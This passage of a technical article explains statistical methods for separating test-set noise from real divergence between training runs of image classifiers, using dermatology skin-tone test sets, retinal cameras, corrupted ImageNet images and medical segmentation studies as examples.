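The shortcut is less reliable on a shifted test, where calibration may fail. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement still roughly matched error for many shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But even with pretrained networks, the match broke down for three shifts, including the one from photographs to sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that a group of networks becomes less calibrated as its members disagree more. They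 also point out that checking calibration on new data requires labels for those data.

When calibration fails, the shortcut can overestimate the noise and hide real divergence. Suppose the models misclassify 30% of 500 patients at a new hospital, and their accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The shortcut gives a noise estimate of 1.7 points, which leaves about 0.5 points of divergence. But if the models mostly fail on the same patients and disagree on only 10% of cases, the actual noise is 1.0 point, which leaves 1.5 points of divergence. A developer who already has several runs should estimate the noise from pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) or D instead of the error rate.

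Jordan used the per-example formula to measure variation under shift. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. The formula removes noise from both figures, so noise cannot explain the difference between them.

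### Permutation tests and the jackknife

With few runs, the estimate of real divergence is uncertain, so researchers also calculate how often chance alone would produce a spread as large as the one they observed.

A *permutation test* checks whether a difference could be due to chance by shuffling labels that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. If b of m random shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that the commonly used b/m is too small and can be zero, which no valid p-value can be.

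D'Amour and colleagues use such a test to check whether some models are systematically better than others. The null hypothesis is that errors fall at random among the models. A developer can run the test by shuffling, separately for each case, which models got it wrong. If three of ten models misclassify a patient, each shuffle assigns those three errors to three models at random. This preserves the number of errors on each patient but removes any model's tendency to be wrong more often than the others. The average variance after shuffling equals Jordan's noise term. For 50 networks tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the observed spread was consistent with chance (p = 0.20), but on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings, it was larger than chance would explain.

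A similar check is to compare runs in pairs. If all runs are equally good, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this check to language models trained with different seeds. More pairs than expected differed significantly on one question-answering benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations.

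To study divergence within subgroups, D'Amour and colleagues shuffle the skin-type labels of the test cases and recalculate the spread between models in each random group. These groups are the same sizes as the real ones. The null hypothesis is that the models' accuracies vary no more within a skin type than within a random group of that size. A small p-value therefore can't be due to group size, but it can be due to the difficulty of the cases. Noise is greatest on cases that about half the runs get wrong, so the accuracies of equally good models will vary more in a group with many such cases. Using σ̂² instead of the raw variance, in both the real and the shuffled groups, reduces this problem. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups on which a classifier performs unusually well or badly, deals with a related problem by giving its random groups the same balance of classes as the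 real one.

The *jackknife* helps when a developer wants to compare spreads on two separate test sets, such as images from familiar cameras and images from a new one. It measures how much the between-run standard deviation changes when the developer leaves out one image at a time. If s₍ᵢ₎ is the value without image i and s̄ is the average of these values, the standard error is

SE = √[((n − 1)/n) × Σ(s₍ᵢ₎ − s̄)²].

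The difference between the two spreads, divided by its standard error, gives

z = (s_new − s_familiar) / √(SE²_new + SE²_familiar).

A z above about 1.64 rejects the null hypothesis that the two standard deviations are equal, at the 5% level in a one-sided test. D'Amour and colleagues obtained a z of 2.47 for a new camera, with 287 images from that camera and 3,712 in the ordinary test set. But a smaller test set inflates the standard deviation, and a jackknife standard error doesn't correct for that. If the standard deviation came entirely from noise with the same variance per image, it would be √(3,712/287) ≈ 3.6 times as large on the smaller set. It would be fairer to subtract the noise from both standard deviations before comparing them, or to compare the new camera with random sets of 287 ordinary images.

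A developer may instead want to compare the average scores of two pipelines. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces the *Multi-Bootstrap* for this. The procedure repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test cases with replacement and recalculates the difference in average score, so the resulting confidence interval covers uncertainty from both sources. If each seed yields one model from each pipeline, as when both start from the same pretrained network, the procedure resamples the two models as a pair.

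### Size, unpredictability and systematic difference

Even a trivial spread can be statistically significant if the test set is large enough. D'Amour and colleagues therefore check three properties before attributing variation on a stress test to underspecification.

Researchers first measure the size of the divergence. When the stress test and the ordinary test use the same scale, they compare the standard deviation between runs on the two tests. Otherwise, they compare the spread on the stress test with an outside reference, such as the typical difference between two architectures. A spread as large as the gain from a new architecture matters in practice because the choice of seed could cancel that gain.

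They also use the Spearman correlation to check whether ordinary accuracy predicts the stress-test score. The correlation is 1 if both tests rank the models identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A strong correlation would suggest that the tolerance was too wide and that the set includes some models that are simply worse.

A weak correlation is harder to interpret, because most of the variation in ordinary accuracy may be noise. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation was 0.033 for true accuracy and 0.149 for observed accuracy, a ratio of about 0.22. Even a stress test that ranked the models perfectly by true ordinary accuracy would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.22 with their ordinary test scores. A weak correlation means that the ordinary test can't identify the models that do well under stress, but the underlying abilities may still be related.

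Finally, D'Amour and colleagues look for systematic differences between the models. In many cases, they consider a large enough spread sufficient evidence. In others, they add permutation tests, whose p-values they treat as descriptive, or examine the outputs directly. For example, they plot predicted risks against observed frequencies to see whether two models with similar accuracy make different kinds of error.

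### Testing many subgroups

A stratified test may involve dozens of comparisons, and each one can give a false positive. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Chance alone produces an accuracy gap between the best and worst groups even if a model works equally well for everyone, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) note in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of six groups, and the test set contains 100 patients from each. The standard error of each group's measured accuracy is three percentage points, so the best and worst groups will differ by about 7.6 points on average.

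The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 20 tests at an overall level of 5% require p-values below 0.0025. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each subgroup with all remaining patients. The smallest of D'Amour and colleagues' four skin-type p-values, 0.03, becomes 0.12 after the same correction.

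Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction is never less powerful than the original. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) use it in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging. They warn against choosing subgroups to test after seeing the results, because correcting for the listed tests can't account for comparisons a researcher has already made by eye. *SubROC* searches for subgroups in one part of the data and tests them in another.

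Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false alarm. A developer who is only screening for groups that deserve a closer look may do better to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. This usually detects more real differences but also lets in some false ones. Lotfinia and colleagues used it for 117 chest X-ray models tested at two hospitals, and whether they found differences between race groups depended on the measure. The groups did not differ significantly in how well any model ranked patients with a finding above those without. But at a decision threshold shared by all groups, false-positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

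Corrections also assume valid p-values, but repeated images from the same patient can make p-values too small. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore resample whole patients. In a permutation test, the developer should likewise keep each patient's images together.

With m shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a test that must reach 0.0025 needs at least 399 shuffles. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, where b/m, the fraction of shuffles at least as extreme as the real result, would be exactly zero for about 30 genes even if none had any effect. Those 30 would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing. When thousands of shuffles per test would take too long, *permApprox* (2026) estimates very small p-values by fitting a curve to the most extreme shuffled results, constrained to keep the estimates above zero.

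## Test sets divided by skin tone in dermatology

Many skin conditions look different on light and dark skin. Redness, for example, often appears purple, brown or gray on dark skin (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026, *CAMEO*). Most collections of skin images contain far more light skin than dark, so a classifier's overall accuracy mainly reflects its performance on light-skinned patients. If a group makes up 3% of the test set, a ten-point fall in accuracy for that group lowers the overall figure by only 0.3 points. A stratified test scores each group separately, so it shows the full ten-point fall.

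### Building the test

The developer first chooses an attribute across which the model should work equally well, and divides the test cases by it into groups, or strata. This has to happen before anyone sees the results, because finer groups tend to produce larger gaps. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), performance gaps were larger on every measure with six skin-tone groups than with three. On one dataset, the gap in F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, grew by 33 to 42 percentage points. Some of the six groups were so small that a few errors could greatly change their scores.

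Each image needs a skin-tone label, and each group needs enough cases for the chosen metric. In a group of 40 images with ten cancers, accuracy is based on all 40 images, but sensitivity, the share of cancers that the model detects, is based on only the ten cancers. The developer should fix the metric and any decision threshold it depends on in advance.

A test set divided by skin tone can show whether a model is less accurate for some patients, and whether accuracy for those patients varies between training runs. If every run is 10 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, retraining with new seeds won't help, and the developer should look at the data. If the gap is 2 points in one run and 18 in another, the seed makes a large difference to dark-skinned patients.

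### Ten classifiers from one pipeline

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to identify the skin condition in a clinical photograph. All ten had the same pretraining on ImageNet and differed only in the random starting weights of their fine-tuning layers. The researchers measured accuracy separately by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest).

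The networks differed more in accuracy on individual skin types than overall, particularly on types II and IV. Some networks would therefore have looked fairer than others, although the same pipeline produced them all. But accuracy also varies more by chance in small groups, so D'Amour and colleagues applied their permutation test to types II to V.

| Fitzpatrick type | Test images | Permutation p-value |
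|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the variation in skin type IV looks larger than chance would explain, but it is no longer significant after correction for four tests. D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and conclude only that skin type deserves special attention.

The result for type V is inconclusive. D'Amour and colleagues expected 109 images to be too few for a reliable answer, and they give no p-values for types I and VI. Yet runs might well differ most on dark skin, because training data for it are scarce. In *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022) describe a diagnostic algorithm trained on 510 images of type V and 46 of type VI, which were 3.2% and 0.3% of its training set.

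### How many images a group needs

Suppose that exactly one of two runs is correct on 15% of a group's images. If the runs are about equally accurate, the standard error of their accuracy gap is √(0.15/n), where n is the number of images in the group. This is 3.7 percentage points for 109 images and 1.4 points for 798. To be significant at the 5% level, a gap would have to exceed about 7.3 points in the smaller group and 2.7 points in the larger one.

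Chance differences look larger when ten runs are compared at once. If ten equally good runs differ from one another at the same 15% rate, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about eight points in a group of 109 images and three points in a group of 798. A developer needs about 470 images in the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference between two particular runs.

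It is harder still to show that the seed changes the gap *between* two groups, because both groups contribute noise. For groups of 109 and 798 images, the standard error of the difference between two runs' gaps is

√(0.15/109 + 0.15/798) ≈ 0.040,

or 4.0 points. One run's gap would have to be nearly eight points larger than the other's to be significant.

### Who labels skin tone

Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to record how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, not its color. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that the original version had no categories for darker-skinned patients. The Monk scale, created by Ellis Monk, instead has ten color swatches that annotators match to skin by eye.

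In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales with readings from a colorimeter, which measures skin color directly. They recruited 64 patients spread evenly over the Fitzpatrick types. Two raters who saw the patients in person agreed well on Monk shades, with a κ of 0.75 when near misses counted as partial agreement. Measured colors overlapped considerably between categories on both scales, but Monk shades separated the colors somewhat better.

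Most datasets contain only photographs. When online annotators judged Fitzpatrick type from Weir and colleagues' close-up images, they matched the type recorded in the clinic 55.8% of the time. Agreement was 79.6% for type VI but only 36.1% for type IV. If D'Amour and colleagues' labels were similarly unreliable, their type IV group included many patients of other types.

Agreement also depends on who the annotators are. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three people rated facial photographs of 90 hospital patients. Each annotator was consistent, but κ between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.29 to 0.64. Annotators also favored the middle of both scales, while patients more often rated themselves at the extremes. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) found systematic differences between annotators from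 different regions and recommended collecting several labels per image from a diverse group.

Many disagreements about skin tone labels are small. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators chose the same Monk shade for 38.8% of people but came within one shade for 88%, so merging neighboring shades would remove some of the disagreement. *Skin Deep* (2023) found less agreement on patches of skin than on faces, so dermatology images may be harder to label.

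Labeling skin type doesn't always require experts. Groh and colleagues found that, on 320 textbook images, crowds agreed with dermatologists about as well as dermatologists agreed with one another. An algorithm that calculated skin type from pixel colors did worse. Weir and colleagues also found that colors extracted from close-up images agreed very poorly with colorimeter readings.

Random errors in skin tone labels make real accuracy gaps look smaller. If a model's accuracy differs by ten points between two groups, but a fifth of the images in each labeled group belong in the other, the measured gap is only six points. The choice of skin tone scale matters too. Weir and colleagues ran an existing melanoma classifier on benign lesions and found that its risk scores differed more clearly between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types.

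### The available test sets

Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021) introduced Fitzpatrick17k, which covers 114 conditions, in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. Their network was most accurate on skin types similar to those in its training data. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues, 2021) presents Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), the first public set to combine diverse skin tones with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. In *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*, Ward, Li and colleagues (2024) describe collecting the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN) from volunteers. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists newer collections from Africa and India. Weir and colleagues' patient images are also public, in Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center's *MSKCC Skin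 Tone Labeling Dataset*.

| Test set | Images | Source | Skin-tone information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,577 | Two online atlases | Fitzpatrick types from crowds | Near-duplicate images |
| DDI | 656 | Stanford | Three Fitzpatrick groups | Few images per group |
| SCIN | 10,408 | US internet users | Fitzpatrick and Monk estimates | Few very dark shades or tumors |
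| PASSION | 4,145 | Children in sub-Saharan Africa | Focus on pigmented skin | Little light skin for comparison |
| DermaCon-IN | 5,450 | India | Fitzpatrick and Monk labels | One country |
| MSKCC | 4,879 | 64 patients at a US cancer center | Fitzpatrick, Monk and colorimeter | 10 to 12 patients per Fitzpatrick type |

The total number of images can be misleading because some skin-tone groups may have few of them. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, used an independent audit to remove near-duplicates from Fitzpatrick17k, which left 11,394 images. In the subset they studied, this removed 43% of the dark-skin images but 23% of the light-skin images. In SCIN, less than 1.5% of contributors have one of the three darkest Monk shades, or about 75 of 5,033 contributions at most. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and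 Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) reports that a common split of DDI leaves 41 to 48 test images per skin-tone group, and calls for larger test sets.

A model's accuracy can differ between skin-tone groups because the groups contain different mixes of diseases, even if skin tone itself has no effect. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on moles and 60% accurate on rashes, whatever the patient's skin tone. If moles make up 80% of the light-skin group and 30% of the dark-skin group, accuracy will be 84% for light skin and 69% for dark skin. A developer can avoid this by comparing groups within each disease, or by giving each disease the same weight in every group.

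In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of which diseases a dataset contains. They fitted simple classifiers to the internal features of a network trained on skin cancers. Balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, was 0.62 on familiar cancer datasets and 0.21 on SCIN, where tumors make up less than 5% of cases. On DDI, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18 for the four networks tested. The cancer network did worst on the lightest group, while a general-purpose image network did worst on the darkest.

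These results support the claim that unfamiliar diseases were the larger problem, but they give only a rough estimate of the skin-tone effect. The DDI test groups had 55 to 77 images. If three groups of 65 images all had a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about ten points between the best and worst groups. All four confidence intervals for the gap lie above zero, but that is weak evidence of a real difference, because subtracting the worst accuracy from the best can't give a negative number.

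Expert labels for visible signs can also depend on skin tone. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues compared images of the same disease and found that the odds of an annotator marking redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. Annotators may have missed redness that was hard to see, although the study could not confirm this. If they did, a model that learned to miss the same redness would score well against their labels, so the test could overstate its performance on dark skin.

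### Gaps that change with the seed

Studies outside dermatology show that measured fairness gaps can vary widely between training runs. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network 50 times to predict income. The gap between women and men in true-positive and false-positive rates varied much more between runs than the F1 score did, because predictions were less stable for the underrepresented group.

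Nearly all of this variation came from the order of the training data. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed the order and changed only the starting weights, the spread fell sharply. In Summers and Dinneen's image networks, by contrast, either source produced about the same variation in overall accuracy. If skin classifiers behave like the income network, D'Amour and colleagues underestimated the spread by varying only the starting weights.

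A speech recognition experiment had enough test data to distinguish real differences between training runs from sampling noise. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) fine-tuned one model with six random seeds on 460 hours of speech. Across the six runs, the word error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on ordinary held-out speech, but by 4.68 points for Black speakers in a separate test set of 26,471 recordings. The 95% confidence interval for a single run on those speakers was 1.76 points wide.

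Ginjala and colleagues also trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three levels of audio compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%, but compression accounted for about 90% of the variance in gaps by age and gender. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech greatly reduced the seed's influence. Researchers therefore have to measure the seed's effect for each pipeline and attribute.

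There is still little evidence from repeated training runs in dermatology. Shah and colleagues trained classifiers 20 times to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, using training data balanced by skin type. They report AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The average AUC was 0.83 for skin types I–II, 0.86 for III–IV and 0.93 for V–VI, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 between runs. The runs differed in their data splits as well as their random seeds, so the standard deviations don't isolate the effect of the seed.

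The higher score on dark skin is also uncertain, because each group had only 50 test images. The sampling error of the 0.10 difference is about 0.07 for a single run, calculated with a standard formula. Averaging over 20 runs removes only part of that error, because every run used the same test images.

Attia and Mukherjee trained a melanoma classifier with five seeds and tested it on 342 images. The between-run standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points, about what Jordan's shortcut predicts from test-set noise alone. When they replaced the skin around each lesion with synthetic skin of another tone, the standard deviation rose to 3.1 points. By the shortcut, noise accounts for about 1.9 points of this, which leaves 2.4 points of apparent real divergence. But with only five runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 1.9 to 8.9 points, so noise could explain nearly all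 of the variation. The five-seed comparison did not include their 100 real images of dark skin.

A real spread of two or three points between runs could easily go undetected in DDI's small groups. If pairs of runs differ in correctness on 15% of images, noise alone produces a standard deviation in accuracy between runs of 4.3 points with 41 images and 3.1 points with 77. Reducing it to two points would take about 190 images per group.

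## New cameras, new hospitals and corrupted images

A test set divided by skin tone contains only images that the developer already has. Shifted tests use images from new cameras or hospitals, or deliberately corrupted ones. Eche, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, argued that stress tests should become as standard in radiology as crash tests are in the car industry. However, *Exploring Model Generalizability* cites a review in which only 83 of 6,018 papers tested a model on outside data, and *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes a lack of consensus on what stress testing includes.

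Models usually do somewhat worse on outside data. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that all six models it covered did worse, and that the largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. But a developer can't tell from a drop in one model's score whether the cause is structural failure or underspecification, and so still has to test several training runs.

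### Real devices and simulated faults

A developer can build a shifted test by keeping all images from one camera or hospital out of training and validation, then scoring every model on them. These images capture the new device's real effects on a picture, including those nobody would have thought to simulate.

A new hospital also brings different patients, a different share of sick people and different labeling habits, so a poor score doesn't show which change caused it. Matching the patients removes some of this ambiguity. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* selected chest X-rays from the new scanner so that age groups and pneumonia cases appeared in the same proportions as in the original test set. But matching discards images, and labeled images from a new device are usually already scarce.

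A developer can also test a model on corrupted copies of the ordinary test images, made by adding noise or blur, reducing the contrast or compressing the files. The patients, labels and number of images stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the corruption. The developer can increase the corruption step by step to find where accuracy starts to fall. But the test covers only the faults the developer thought of, usually one at a time, whereas a real camera may change color, sharpness and framing together.

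### Choosing corruptions that a device can produce

Adding snow to images is a reasonable way to test a model that uses a car's camera, but it is pointless for one that reads X-rays. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) matches corruptions to 12 medical datasets, based on a review of the faults that each kind of imaging produces. All 12 datasets get file compression and pixelation, and the table lists some of the other corruptions.

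| Images | Simulated faults |
|---|---|
| Microscope slides of tissue or blood | Stain deposits, air bubbles, poor focus, motion blur |
| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT | Electronic noise, blur, altered brightness and contrast |
| Close-up images of skin lesions | Black corners from the instrument, printed characters, noise, blur |
| Photographs of the retina | Dim light, low contrast, noise, poor focus, motion blur |
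| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, low contrast |

Each corruption comes in five strengths. For a brightness increase, the multiplier might run from 1.1 at the mildest level to 1.9 at the strongest. A developer preparing for a particular device can choose more suitable strengths than a general scale provides by measuring brightness, sharpness and noise in a batch of images from that device. These images don't need diagnoses. A specialist should still be able to read an image at the strongest level, because missing a disease that is no longer visible doesn't show a flaw in the model.

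Di Salvo and colleagues found that networks with similar accuracy on clean images could differ greatly on corrupted ones. Average balanced accuracy across the 12 datasets fell from 79.8% to 59.4% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer. Because each figure is an average over three seeds, the results don't show how much reruns of one architecture differ.

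A corruption is a much weaker stress test once a model has trained on it. When Di Salvo and colleagues added their corruptions to the training images of a small network, its average AUC on corrupted test images rose by 9.2 points. The gain was only 4.0 points when they left the tested category of corruption, such as blur or noise, out of training. Many pipelines vary brightness and blur during training, so a developer should check the training settings before choosing the tests.

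### A retinal camera absent from training

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. All ten started from the same network pretrained on ImageNet and were fine-tuned on the same images from the United States and India. Only the random starting weights for fine-tuning differed. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used images from a fifth.

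AUC varied more between runs on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary ones (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007), but this jackknife comparison doesn't correct for the smaller test set. The researchers also compared the new camera with each familiar camera type separately, which is fairer because those groups are smaller than the full test set. AUC varied more on the new camera's images than on those from most of the familiar types, but not all.

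The calibration curves, which plot predicted risk against observed frequency, are stronger evidence. For two of the ten networks, the curves nearly coincided on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly separated on the fifth. Such a difference may not affect AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients. But a clinic that refers everyone with a predicted risk above 20% to a specialist could refer very different numbers of patients depending on which network it uses, even if both networks rank the patients identically. However, this is only one of the 45 possible pairs of networks, so it doesn't show how common such a separation is.

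### Fifty networks on corrupted photographs

The same researchers also tested models on everyday photographs, for which they had far more test images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on some 300 million images. They tested both sets of models on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted versions of the ordinary ImageNet test images, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the between-run standard deviation in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for corruptions at their highest strength.

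| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks trained with the same code and data would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images.

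Test-set noise can't account for this. If the average error rate is e, noise contributes a variance of at most e(1 − e)/n, whichever images the networks get wrong. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the largest standard deviation that noise could produce on pixelated images is

√(0.803 × 0.197/50,000) ≈ 0.0018,

or 0.18 percentage points, and the observed figure is about 13 times that. Brightness is a different matter. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.20 points for BiT, so noise might explain its whole spread there.

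Accuracy varied much less between networks on ObjectNet than on the harsher corruptions, but the networks often gave different answers for the same image. Two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images from the same categories and 16.0% of all ordinary images. For BiT, the figures were 25.3%, 9.4% and 6.4%. Some of this increase is expected, because networks that are often wrong can be wrong in many different ways. The permutation test gives better evidence that some networks were systematically better than others on ObjectNet, with p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and p < 0.0005 for BiT. On ordinary images, the spread in accuracy was consistent with chance for both models (p = 0.47 for BiT).

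Larger-scale pretraining raised accuracy but didn't remove the differences between runs. BiT's spread between runs was smaller than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but larger on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet. All 30 BiT networks started from one pretrained network, so the spread doesn't include variation from the pretraining seed. However, the researchers used three different schemes for setting the starting weights in fine-tuning, which may have increased the spread.

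Nobody would deploy a network that is right about 9% of the time, so even large differences between such networks have little practical importance. The BiT results matter more because those networks remained moderately accurate. Tests with milder corruption would show whether the runs start to differ before accuracy collapses.

### Reruns on polyps, brain tumors and glaucoma

Medical studies from 2026 have repeated training runs on images from several hospitals. Chen, Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, trained a network to outline polyps in colonoscopy images. They kept the same training and validation images in every run and changed only the training seed, so differences between runs can't come from the data split. They scored each outline with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by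 the sum of their areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Test set | Images | Mean Dice over five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG, a source of training data | 100 | 0.915 | 0.005 |
| CVC-ClinicDB, a source of training data | 62 | 0.918 | 0.006 |
| CVC-ColonDB, a new source | 380 | 0.765 | 0.014 |
| ETIS-LaribPolypDB, a new source | 196 | 0.744 | 0.020 |

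The new test sets are larger than the familiar ones, so small samples can't explain their greater spread. Harder images could still be noisier. For noise alone to produce the spread on ETIS, a typical image's Dice score would need a standard deviation between runs of 0.020 × √196 = 0.28. If half the runs outline a polyp well (0.9) and half miss it completely, the standard deviation for that image is 0.45, and about 40% of the images would have to be like this. That seems unlikely, although errors on several frames of the same polyp would tend to occur together, which would add to the noise. Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed standard deviation.

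The seed could change the study's conclusion about network design. An extra processing block raised the score on ETIS from 0.738 to 0.766, but 0.766 comes from the best of the five seeds on that test set. The five-seed average with the block is 0.744, so much of the apparent gain may be luck. Chen and colleagues could not have avoided this by choosing the run with the best validation score, since that run tied for last place on CVC-ColonDB.

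Divergence doesn't always grow at a new hospital. Kaşkaya and Şen (2026), in *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, compared two ways of outlining brain tumors in MRI scans. One uses a detector to draw a box around the tumor and a second network to outline what is inside. The other uses a single network that needs no box. They used three seeds each to train the detector of the tumor core, which excludes the surrounding swelling, and the adapter, a small trainable addition to the single network. The table gives the range of average Dice across the seeds.

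| Patients | Two-step system | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| 24 from the training source | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 39 from a Spanish hospital | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| 95 from Nigeria (BraTS-Africa) | 0.058 | 0.019 |

The two-step system varied most on the Nigerian scans and hardly at all on the Spanish ones, while the single network varied most on the Spanish scans. Three seeds and only 24 patients from the training source are too few to infer a general rule from these ranges. The variation on the Nigerian scans does matter for choosing between the systems, because the two-step system scored above the single network's 0.696 with one detector seed, below it with another, and within 0.001 of it with the third. For the whole tumor, the single network's lead was much larger than the effect of changing the detector seed.

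The study also shows how a test at a real site can mislead. The researchers' code assumed that the background of every scan had the value zero, but the Spanish scans had a negative background. The code therefore discarded a median of 43% to 62% of the brain, depending on the type of scan. Detector errors seemed to lower the Dice score at the Spanish hospital by 0.069 before the researchers corrected this, and by 0.018 afterwards. In Nigeria, the two-step system scored below 0.5 on the whole tumor for nine of the 95 patients. An automatic check placed four of those nine tumors low in the brain near the midline, where it found none of the tumors in the 258 patients used to train the detector. Unfamiliar tumor positions may have contributed to the failures, along with scan quality.

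In *Beyond Accuracy*, Alhasson, Alharbi and Alluwimi (2026) tested six glaucoma models on retinal photographs from four public datasets. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all four. The best model's average accuracy fell from 87.0% on the dataset it was trained on to 56.9% on the others. The researchers chose each decision threshold on the training dataset, so part of this fall may reflect differences in the share of patients with glaucoma, which ranged from about 26% to 73% across the datasets. But AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, also fell, from 0.90 to 0.58 (0.5 is chance).

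These results are strong evidence that the models transfer poorly, but only weak evidence of underspecification. All six models lost much of their accuracy, as they would if they had learned misleading cues specific to each dataset. Alhasson and colleagues repeated the experiments with five seeds and found noticeable variation, but the seeds apparently also changed which images were used for training and testing. The smallest dataset has only 101 images, with about 20 in each test, so sampling noise would also be large.

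### Do corruptions predict failure on real devices?

The polyp study allows a rough comparison between corrupted images and new datasets. Chen and colleagues also blurred, compressed, brightened and otherwise degraded their test images, apparently using only the run with seed 2025. On the two familiar datasets, no corruption lowered Dice by more than 0.033, and some raised it slightly. The same run scored 0.13 to 0.16 lower on clean images from the two new datasets than on clean images from the familiar ones. Anyone who relied on these mild corruptions would have expected the network to perform well on new datasets. However, the new datasets may contain harder polyps, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the equipment.

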